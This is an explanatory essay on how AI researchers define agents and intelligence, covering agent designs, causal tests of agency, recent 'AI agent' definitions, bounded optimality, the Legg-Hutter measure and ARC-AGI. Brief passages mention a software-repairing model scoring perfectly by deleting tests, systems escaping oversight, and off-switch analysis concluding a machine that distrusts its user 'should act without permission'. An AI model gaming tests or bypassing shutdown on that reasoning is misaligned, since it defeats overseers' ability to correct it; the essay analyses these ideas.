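Environments also differ in whether the agent or its designer knows how they work, which is separate from whether the agent can see everything in them. A solitaire player knows the rules but can't see the face-down cards, while someone starting a new video game may see the whole screen without knowing what the buttons do.

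Some of these classifications depend on how broadly the designer defines the task. Medical diagnosis is a series of unconnected problems if the system only names a disease from a list of symptoms. Once the system can order tests and follow the patient's progress, each decision affects the next.

### Five agent designs

The simplest design is a reflex agent, which responds to the current percept and ignores the past. The vacuum cleaner is one, and a driver who brakes on seeing the brake lights of the car in front uses a similar rule. Reflex agents fail easily when they can't perceive something important. If the vacuum cleaner loses its location sensor, it can't tell which way to go from a clean square, and a rule of always moving left will leave it pushing against the wall of A forever. If it chose its direction by tossing a coin, it would reach the other square after two attempts on average.

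A model-based agent copes better because it keeps an estimate of the parts of the world it can't currently perceive. To update this estimate, it needs a model of how the world changes, on its own and in response to the agent's actions, and of how the state of the world affects its percepts. A self-driving taxi can remember that a car was overtaking a moment ago and infer that it is now alongside, even if no camera can see it.

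To decide which way to turn at a junction, a taxi needs a destination as well as knowledge of the state of the world. A goal-based agent has a description of what it is trying to achieve, such as reaching that destination, and works out which actions would achieve it. It may take longer to decide than a reflex agent, but it is easier to redirect. Given a new destination, it can find a new route, whereas the programmer of a reflex agent would have to rewrite its rules for every turn.

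Many routes reach the destination, and some are faster or safer than others. A utility-based agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This lets it trade speed against safety, or weigh an important goal it will probably miss against a minor one it can probably achieve. The utility function is the agent's internal version of the performance measure. If the two differ, even a very capable agent may score badly on the performance measure.

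Learning can improve any of these designs. Besides the part that chooses actions, a learning agent has three others. A critic judges the results against a fixed standard, a learning element uses the criticism to adjust how the agent chooses, and a problem generator suggests experiments that may give worse results at first but provide useful information later. For example, if a taxi swerves left across three lanes, the critic might register other drivers swearing, and the learning element would add a rule against the manoeuvre. Russell and Norvig insist that the standard be outside the agent's control, because otherwise the agent could change it to suit its own behaviour. Samuel's draughts program was an early learning agent.

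### A language model that uses tools

The PEAS scheme also fits a language model that acts through tools, such as one that a company asks to find and repair a fault in its booking software.

| Heading | Language model repairing software |
|---|---|
| Performance measure | The fault is gone, everything else still works, the cost is reasonable, and the system has stayed within its permissions |
| Environment | The company's code and test computers, the web, the person who set the task, and other programmers working on the same code |
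| Actuators | Commands in the model's output that the surrounding software carries out, such as editing a file, running a program or sending a message |
| Sensors | The instructions, the contents of files, error messages, test results and web pages |

Each new message or test result is a percept, which the surrounding software adds to the text the model reads. This is unusually close to the mathematical definition, because the model's input is the percept sequence and a record of its own actions. If the text grows too long, the software has to shorten or summarise it, and the agent depends on an incomplete memory.

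The environment is about as hard as a taxi driver's. The system sees only the files it opens, other people may change the code while it works, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Its actions come in separate steps, so they are easier to log and check than a car's steering.

It is less clear which of the five designs the system has. It can write out a plan and follow it, like a goal-based agent. But its developers did not program a separate list of goals or a model of the world, and observing its agent function would not reveal whether training produced something equivalent. Most of its learning happened during training, when automatic tests and human ratings served as the critic. In many such systems the parameters stay fixed after that, though the system can still use the text so far to adapt during a task.

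The performance measure is the hardest entry to fill in. A company that scored the system only by whether the software passed its tests would repeat the mistake of the owner who paid for dirt, because the system could get a perfect score by deleting the tests. The company's managers, the person who typed the request and the model's developer may also want different things. A later version of *Intelligent Agents* allows for the performance measure to be unknown, either because the designer isn't sure how to write it down or because the designer doesn't know who the eventual user will be.

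### "Sense, interpret and act"

Popular explanations often reduce the agent definition to machines that "sense, interpret and act", and some policy texts follow a similar scheme. This phrase resembles two other formulas more closely than it does Russell and Norvig's definition, which has no "interpret" step.

Winston's 1992 definition of AI includes the words "perceive, reason, and act", but it is about computations and doesn't mention agents. Winston also did not always include acting. On the web page for his textbook, he introduces the field by explaining how computers can "reason and perceive".

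The other is sense-plan-act, a way of organising a robot's control system. The robot uses its sensors to build a description of its surroundings, plans a series of actions from it, and carries them out. Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, worked roughly like this. In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks challenged the scheme with robots whose layers of simple behaviour connected sensors to motors without a central plan. "Sense, interpret and act" has "interpret" where Winston had "reason" and roboticists had "plan", but the resemblance doesn't prove that the phrase came from either.

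The added word changes which systems the definition covers. In the textbook, an agent program may interpret its input but doesn't have to. In Russell and Norvig's outline of a simple reflex agent, a function called INTERPRET-INPUT turns a raw percept into a description such as "the car in front is braking". They add that the outline is only conceptual and that a few logic gates could implement it. A table-driven agent interprets nothing, and it is doubtful whether Brooks's robots did, but all of them are agents because they perceive and act.

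The phrase also suggests that acting always comes last, but a pedestrian who turns to look acts in order to perceive. More seriously, it sets no standard of success. A vacuum cleaner that detected dirt, classified it correctly and drove away from it would still sense, interpret and act. The sentence in Russell and Norvig's preface also lacks a standard of success, but their book supplies one through the performance measure and the account of rationality.

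The popular version has some merit. In the third edition's *Introduction*, Russell and Norvig say that every program does something, but that people expect a computer agent to do more: operate autonomously, last for a long time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. The word "interpret" conveys a little of that expectation, which their definition of an agent leaves out.

### Poole and Mackworth's version

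Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also build their textbook around agents. They define AI as the field that studies "the synthesis and analysis of computational agents that act intelligently". Their basic definition of an agent is something that acts in an environment, such as a worm, a thermostat, a company or a country. This definition doesn't mention perception, so even wind and rain wearing away a landscape can count.

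The word "computational" narrows the definition to agents whose decisions can be broken down into basic operations that a physical device could perform, which probably excludes the weather. "Intelligently" narrows it further to agents that act well, which Poole and Mackworth treat as a matter of degree. An agent acts more intelligently if its actions suit its circumstances, goals and limitations, and if it considers both short-term and long-term consequences, learns from experience, and adapts when its environment or goals change.

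They take Russell and Norvig's emphasis on behaviour further. In their view, only an agent's external behaviour determines whether it is intelligent, so nothing can fake intelligence across arbitrary topics. They compare artificial intelligence to a tsunami caused by an underwater bomb, which is artificial but still a real tsunami. Block's table of conversations is a counterexample to this view, though nobody could build it.

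Their definition makes explicit that AI is about agents that act well, a point Russell and Norvig's preface leaves to a later chapter. It also allows for limited computing power from the start. But it is less exact, because it gives no rule for combining the aspects of intelligence into one judgement. Under this definition, an intelligent agent should consider its effects on society and the environment, so an agent that skilfully pursued a harmful goal would be judged less intelligent. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, the same agent could be perfectly rational, and the fault would lie with whoever chose its performance measure.

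## Which systems does the agent definition wrongly include or leave out?

A thermostat is an agent under the textbook definition because it perceives the temperature and acts by switching the heating on or off. It may even be a rational agent if its performance measure is the time a room spends near the chosen temperature. The other five test cases also qualify on a loose reading of "perceive" and "act". The spreadsheet receives two columns of numbers and displays a line, the chess program receives a position and makes a move, the spam filter receives a message and puts it in a folder, and both language-model systems receive text and produce text.

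In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) argued that the word "environment" makes the agent definition too broad. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, every program is an agent, including one that prints the monthly payroll. The definition also covers devices that run no program, such as a thermostat controlled by a metal strip. The word "agent" alone therefore can't distinguish AI from payroll software or heating engineering.

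### Replies to the thermostat objection

Poole and Mackworth can accept the thermostat as an agent because their definition of AI also requires intelligence, which they treat as a matter of degree. By their criteria, a thermostat has very little. Its actions suit its circumstances, and it adapts to a new goal when someone turns the dial, but it doesn't learn or consider long-term consequences. More complicated systems are harder to rank. The chess program looks ahead but doesn't learn, and the spam filter does the opposite. Researchers can manage without a ranking, but anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold, because treating intelligence as a matter of degree doesn't set one.

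In a 1995 passage that Franklin and Graesser quote, Russell and Norvig called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and denied that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. Calling a thermostat an agent adds little because people already understand how it works. McCarthy made the same point about ascribing beliefs to a thermostat. The description is more useful for a chess program, since someone who assumes that the program is trying to win can predict many of its moves without reading the code.

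The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. The observer attributes an objective to the system and expects it to do whatever serves that objective, given the information it has. How useful this is depends partly on the observer. A programmer who can read a spam filter's weights doesn't need the stance, but a user who wonders why a message disappeared might. If "agent" is only a useful description, Russell and Norvig's definition identifies a method of study more than a set of machines. That suits a textbook but doesn't help an inspector classify a product.

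Franklin and Graesser tightened the definition. Their "autonomous agent" is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and affects what it will sense in the future. The agenda can come from evolution or from a designer. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A spell checker that someone runs on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark.

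This definition excludes the spreadsheet. The chess program and the tool-using language model meet it while they are working, because each move or command changes what they receive next. The spam filter is a doubtful case. Franklin and Graesser mention email filtering as a possible task for a software agent, but a filter that only sorts messages does not affect which ones arrive. A filter that retrains on the messages users move out of the junk folder comes closer, because its mistakes change its later input.

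The thermostat still counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because heating a room changes the temperature it senses. They admitted this, and also that their class of agents was too large to be useful without further requirements. Their feedback condition separates agents from ordinary programs but not AI from other technology, since it includes the thermostat and leaves it unclear whether the spam filter counts.

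### A test that changes the world

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently, and they look for such systems by experiment. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

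Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side three times in four. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice should go left in order to slide right. It should also go left if the ice stays the same but the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse that switches in these cases is responding to what its actions do.

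The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants by making its chance of getting cheese independent of where it lands. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The full procedure changes one part of the system at a time, keeps the others fixed, and records which behaviours change. Kenton and colleagues prove that this identifies every decision and objective correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

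Suppose someone alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so under this test the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about this change, they would have built the thermostat to switch the heater on when the room is warm, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

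A learned controller gives a similar result. Suppose developers train a controller by having it switch a heater on and off at different temperatures and rewarding it for keeping the room near 20 degrees. They then freeze its parameters and install it. If someone alters the heater, the controller makes the same mistake as the thermostat. If the developers retrain it with the altered heater, it learns the opposite rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the frozen controller generally isn't. A controller that kept learning after installation could qualify as an agent by itself.

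They regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This helps trace where a dangerous goal came from, but it makes the test a poor way to classify products. The test excludes many learned systems that everybody calls AI unless it counts the design process, and then almost any product might qualify, since its makers would have designed it differently if it had affected the world differently.

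The result also depends on what the investigator includes in the model. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the test identifies the mouse's position as its goal.

A system can sometimes adapt even when its parameters are frozen. Suppose a command that used to copy files now deletes them. If a tool-using language model reads a warning about the change and chooses another command, it has adapted without retraining, much as a person would. The hand-coded chess program can adapt to a change in the rules of chess only if someone edits the rules stored in it.

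### Does a predictor act?

In a spam filter, the model calculates the probability that a message is junk, and the surrounding software moves the message. Moving a message is clearly an action, but calculating a probability is one only if any output counts as an action. Poole and Mackworth take the broad view that an artificial agent can act by giving a person advice. On that view, a model acts even if it only labels a message "probably junk", and a language model acts when it answers a single prompt.

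The causal test can help identify a predictor's objective. Suppose the mail software swaps its folders, so that suspected junk goes to the inbox. Retraining would not change the filter, because its training score depends on how well its probabilities match people's labels, not on where messages end up. Influencing the mailbox is therefore not the filter's objective. The heating controller's reward, by contrast, depended on the room's temperature. Retraining would change the filter if the developers changed the scoring, so the filter can count as an agent whose objective is accuracy. Kenton and colleagues classify a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring, as an agent in this way.

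A language model's initial training resembles the filter's, since the model's guess about the next fragment can't change the text it is learning from. In later training, developers often reward answers that people like or programs that pass tests, so the model's output helps produce the result being rewarded. A chatbot trained this way is more than a pure predictor, even if it answers only one prompt.

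A definition of AI that required a system to do more than produce an output would exclude systems that only label images or estimate medical risks. That would be far too narrow, because the neural network that made AI popular again after 2012 was an image classifier.

### How "AI agent" became a narrower term

The software developer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter and used a language model to sort them into 13 groups. By September 2025 he thought that engineers had settled on one: a language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison 2025, *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). The following month, he objected to an OpenAI press pack that used a different definition. It defined an agent as a system that can work independently on a user's behalf, which might include a payroll program.

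Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system a workflow if programmers fix the sequence of model calls and tools in advance, and an agent if the language model directs its own process and chooses its tools. A system that always searches a database, summarises the results and emails them is a workflow, however good the summaries are.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) declined to define "agent" and used criteria that they could apply to products. They required autonomy, complex goals, interaction with an environment, and generality. In practice, a system had to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and have permission to change things on a computer. The threshold of three calls is arbitrary but easy to check. They excluded systems that could only converse, and chatbots that used web search mainly to find and summarise information.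 After applying further criteria, such as public availability and market significance, they indexed 30 of 95 candidates.

Other recent papers also exclude plain chatbots. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) says ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic, but a system that carried out a whole literature review would. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) leaves out chat interfaces that only answer questions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) says it follows the classical view of agents, but its definition adds persistent objectives and planning over several steps, which Russell and Norvig did not require.

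The definitions differ on human supervision. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) requires a system to deliver finished work without human intervention at intermediate steps, so a coding system that asked permission before each change would not qualify. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* includes "explicit human oversight" in the definition. That is a mistake, because a system that escaped oversight would no longer count as agentic, even though safety researchers are especially concerned about such systems. Staufer and colleagues accept systems that still rely on a person for critical decisions, which better fits products on the market.

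The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a system that perceives, acts and uses tools as needed, and generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents. A single language model repairing software would be an AI agent but not agentic AI in the OECD's sense. Many other writers use the two terms interchangeably.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality instead of drawing a single boundary. They profile ChatGPT-3.5, a Waymo car and a language model with tools. These profiles preserve more information than a yes-or-no test, but they don't answer the everyday question of whether a product is an "AI agent".

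The table compares the results for the six test cases. The causal test here covers only the finished system, not its designers or training process.

| Test case | Textbook agent | Autonomous agent (1996) | Causal test | "AI agent" in recent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Spreadsheet regression | On a loose reading | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | During a game | If someone updates its rules | No |
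| Spam filter | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Chatbot | Yes | Doubtful | Perhaps, within a conversation | No |
| Tool-using language model | Yes | During a task | Probably | Yes |

The textbook sense of "agent" covers too much to define AI, while the recent sense covers only one of the six. A reader who takes "AI is the study of agents" in the recent sense will conclude that chess programs, spam filters and ordinary chatbots are not AI. So far, legislation has rarely depended on the distinction. *Mind The Gap* (2026) found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI, and existing laws generally cover such systems under broader terms.

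### Rationality on a real computer

Russell has also criticised the rational-agent definition for setting an impossible task, since nobody can work out perfectly rational play even in chess, which is far simpler than the real world.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), considered several alternatives. A program with "calculative rationality" eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started, but such a chess program might take 10^50 times too long. "Metalevel rationality" means choosing the best combination of calculation and action for each decision, but deciding what to calculate also takes calculation, and can be harder than the original problem.

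They proposed judging whole programs instead of individual actions. If V is the expected performance of program l on machine M in environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

Suppose a car's computer has half a second to decide whether to brake. One program takes 0.1 seconds and is right 80 per cent of the time, another takes 0.4 seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time, and a third is always right but takes two seconds. The second program is the best choice because the third finishes too late. On a computer five times as fast, the third would finish in time and become the best choice.

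A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find it. Even 1,000 bits of memory can hold any one of about 10^301 programs. Russell and Subramanian constructed provably optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. But *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey that otherwise favours bounded optimality, says it may be unachievable in some cases and is difficult in practice.

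Russell and Subramanian also offered a weaker standard. Roughly, a program meets it if a computer faster by some fixed factor would let it match the best program. It is easier to prove that a program meets this standard, but a self-driving car's program could meet it and still drive worse than the best program if the car lacks the faster computer.

Bounded optimality doesn't exclude the thermostat either. A thermostat's metal strip can implement very few rules, and the usual one is probably the best of them, which would make the thermostat boundedly optimal. Russell and Subramanian suggested defining AI as the study of bounded optimality, particularly in complex environments and on reasonably powerful computers. This emphasis shifts attention away from thermostats, but "complex" and "reasonably powerful" are again matters of degree. The two wrote that their proposal "may, or may not, stand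 the test of time".

### When the objective is wrong

A bounded-optimal program can still pursue a badly chosen objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell used "standard model" to mean giving a machine a fixed objective and building it to achieve that objective as well as possible. People usually can't state everything they want. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A more capable machine may do more damage by pursuing an incompletely stated objective.

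Kenton and colleagues describe the concern that a recommendation system rewarded for clicks could nudge users towards extreme views, because their clicks would then be easier to predict. This could happen even if the designers didn't want it, because the objective counts clicks and omits the users' opinions.

This argument is good for deciding what to build but weaker for defining AI. A machine that pursues the wrong objective is still AI, and a definition that excluded it would miss some of the systems that most need regulation. The argument is also less convincing for a chess program, whose objective is easy to state and whose actions are confined to a board.

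Russell's alternative, in the textbook's fourth edition, is a machine that is uncertain what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Researchers model this as an "assistance game", in which a person and a robot share an objective but only the person knows what it is. The robot still fits the agent definition, because it picks the action with the best expected score, averaged over the objectives the person might have. But because the objective is shared, Kenton and colleagues' procedure wrongly assigns the person's decisions and the robot's to a single agent.

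*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, explains why uncertainty could make a machine safer. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine waits, and the user permits the action only when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to let the user switch it off. If it were certain that the action was good, waiting would not increase the expected value.

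The result depends on the user's judgement. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than the value of acting without permission, 2, when e is above 0.4. A machine that estimates e to be that high should act without permission.

Ryan Carey raised a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). If programmers wrongly specify which preferences a person might have, the machine can become confident in a wrong answer and lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. The proposal therefore still relies on people to specify those possible preferences correctly in advance.

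Learning preferences from behaviour is also difficult because people make mistakes. A player who loses a chess game by blundering did not want to lose, but a machine can infer this only if it already has some model of the mistakes people make. And when people want incompatible things, accurately learning each person's preferences does not settle whose should prevail.

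## Can intelligence be defined as a quantity?

McCarthy, Poole and Mackworth all treat intelligence as a matter of degree, but none of them supplies a scale. IQ would be a poor scale for machines because it ranks a person against a group of people, and a machine's performance may be far outside that group's range. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to construct a scale that isn't defined in terms of people.

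### Success in every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Many describe intelligence as a property of an agent in an environment, link it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They didn't list learning or understanding separately, because an agent needs these abilities to succeed in many environments.

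Not every definition in the collection fits this summary. For example, the psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, a definition that doesn't mention a goal. Legg and Hutter answered that this only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) states Legg and Hutter's definition mathematically. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. The reward replaces instructions because an experimenter can't assume that every agent understands language. Animal trainers use treats for the same reason. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice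 and change its guess.

The formula adds up the agent's success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all environments μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.
- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
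- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

A trillion zeros in a row have low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print them. A long, irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K), where K is an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, halves the environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity.

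Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same preference for simple patterns.

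Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32.

| Agent | Reward in the simpler environment | Reward in the more complex one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 + 0.031 ≈ 0.156 |

The first agent scores higher, although the second earns more reward in total. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that, across the full set of environments, an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve characters, far too few to state the rules of chess in any ordinary programming language. Playing perfect chess would therefore add almost nothing to an agent's score.

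Legg and Hutter saw a chess program's low score as a strength of the measure. They ranked Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that records which actions have led to rewards, because the basic program can exploit simple patterns in many environments. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would need reprogramming. The hand-coded chess program among the six test cases would score very low for the same reason, and so would the thermostat. The two language-model systems would probably score far above the others, since they can try out patterns in unfamiliar games, but nobody can calculate by how much.

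### A scale that depends on the programming language

No program can calculate K for every environment. Finding the shortest description would mean running all the shorter programs to see what they produce, and some of these never stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can reliably identify which ones.

Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition rather than a practical test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which no finite set of checks can confirm. They also suggest testing agents on a sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that accounts for running time. A test by the researcher José Hernández-Orallo already uses such a measure to grade puzzles. In that test, the sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9.

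The choice of programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, causes a more serious problem. Suppose a different language makes the second environment in the table easy to describe and the first one hard, so that their complexities swap. The first agent's score then falls to 0.031 and the second's rises to 0.266, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

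A theorem limits how much K can vary between programming languages. A translator program lets one language run programs written in another, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length to K. But K is in an exponent, so a difference of three bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of eight. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents.

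In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that with an unrestricted choice of machine, the difference in scores can be as large as the scale allows. Their example was AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it gets the highest possible score if the agent and the measure use the same machine. To give it a very low score, someone can note its first action and choose a machine for which the shortest program describes a world that gives no reward ever again after that action and full reward after any other. That world then largely determines the score. A similar method can bring the score of an agent that does nothing as close to the maximum as one likes. Leike and Hutter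 concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

One reply is that such languages are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some standard language leaves open which language should be the standard. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes symmetry as a desirable property, which means roughly that if an agent is changed to treat rewards as punishments, its new score should be the negative of its old one. This would exclude some languages but would not single out one.

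*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the dependence on language could be an advantage, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. Someone interested in chess could choose a language in which chess-like environments are easiest to program. This reply is workable, but it gives up the claim to a universal scale. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making AIXI explore more can reduce the harm from a badly chosen language, but this improves the agent without changing the scale.

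*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. The razor is certainly a weak basis for the weights. It is a rule for preferring the simpler of two explanations for the same evidence, which doesn't imply that success in a simple world deserves more credit than success in a complicated one.

Researchers can still use the Legg-Hutter measure without calculating exact scores. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the score as a continuum from roughly human-level systems to far more capable ones, which avoids defining an exact threshold for either. That argument relies only on the claim that some agents succeed more widely than others.

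### Adaptation without enough knowledge or time

AIXI ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's scale, but it would not count as intelligent under Wang's definition because it has unlimited computing power. Wang defines intelligence, in wording Chen quotes, as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory and speed, has to respond in time, and may face tasks that nobody prepared it for. It adapts by using its past experience to deal with them.

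This is why Wang denies that a program following a fixed algorithm is intelligent. A sorting program has all the knowledge it needs and, normally, enough time. It performs the same steps whenever it receives the same list, and it doesn't improve with repeated runs. The program only carries out a solution that the algorithm's inventor had to work out.

One objection is that every computer program runs algorithms, including NARS, the reasoning system that Wang is building. Wang replies that NARS has fixed rules for reasoning but no fixed procedure for solving a particular problem. How it handles a question depends on what it has learned and what else it has to process, so the same question may get a different answer later. The distinction is sound, but applying it depends on what counts as a problem. A chess program has a fixed procedure for choosing moves, but its programmers had no ready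 answer for most of the positions it encounters.

The thermostat, the spreadsheet and the chess program all fail Wang's test. The chess program runs short of time, but it doesn't learn from its games. The spam filter passes only if it keeps learning after installation. The chatbot is hard to classify because its parameters stay fixed during use, but it can draw on what a user told it a minute ago. The definition doesn't make clear whether this counts as adapting to experience.

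Chen describes Wang as following Legg and Hutter, but they can't have influenced Wang at first, because they quoted an almost identical definition that Wang had published in 1995. They rejected its reference to resources. They argued that a definition needn't mention limited resources if these are unavoidable, and that if they are avoidable, it would be odd to deny that some unbelievably powerful future machine was intelligent. They added that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

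The rat example doesn't refute Wang, because he doesn't divide ability by brain size. For him, scarcity makes intelligence necessary. The powerful machine is a better objection. If it cured diseases by trying every possible drug in a perfect simulation, most people would probably call it intelligent, and Wang would have to disagree.

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's paper in 2020, including the objections by Rapaport and Stone. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, kept Wang's phrase but narrowed the kind of adaptation that counts, as the title indicates.

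Crosby and Shevlin (2020) had a more substantial complaint in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed that Wang had captured many key components of intelligence, but wanted success at tasks to play a slightly larger role. They thought this would be closer to how people use the word for animals and human experts. It would also suit deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error from rewards. They have a point, since a system could adapt constantly and still achieve very little. But counting success requires deciding how much each task should count, which Legg and Hutter had trouble with.

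### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A skilled system need not be intelligent, because its developers can buy skill in two ways. They can build in knowledge, as the programmers of a hand-coded chess program do, or they can supply enormous amounts of practice. With enough of either, a system can perform very well at a task without being able to handle anything unfamiliar. In its simplest form, Chollet's measure is

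intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond those the system has practised. Suppose two systems become equally good at the same new game, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 40 units of experience and the other needs 990. Adding knowledge and experience gives totals of 50 and 1,000, so the first system is twenty times as intelligent on this measure.

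The spam filter scores low on Chollet's measure because it needs thousands of examples to learn one narrow task. The chess program scores zero because it never acquires a skill. Chollet measures knowledge and experience with the same mathematics used to define K, so nobody can calculate his score exactly either.

Chollet's formula doesn't mention people, but the score depends on which tasks the average includes. He holds that tests of general AI should compare machines with humans and assume basic knowledge similar to that of humans. This makes the measure usable but no longer universal in Legg and Hutter's sense.

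*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. People usually also call it intelligent when an experienced doctor diagnoses a rare disease at once, using knowledge that took decades to acquire.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and counting. The organisers keep some of them private so that developers can't train AI systems on them. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the organisers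 included only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

AI systems have nearly caught up on both. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents per puzzle. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

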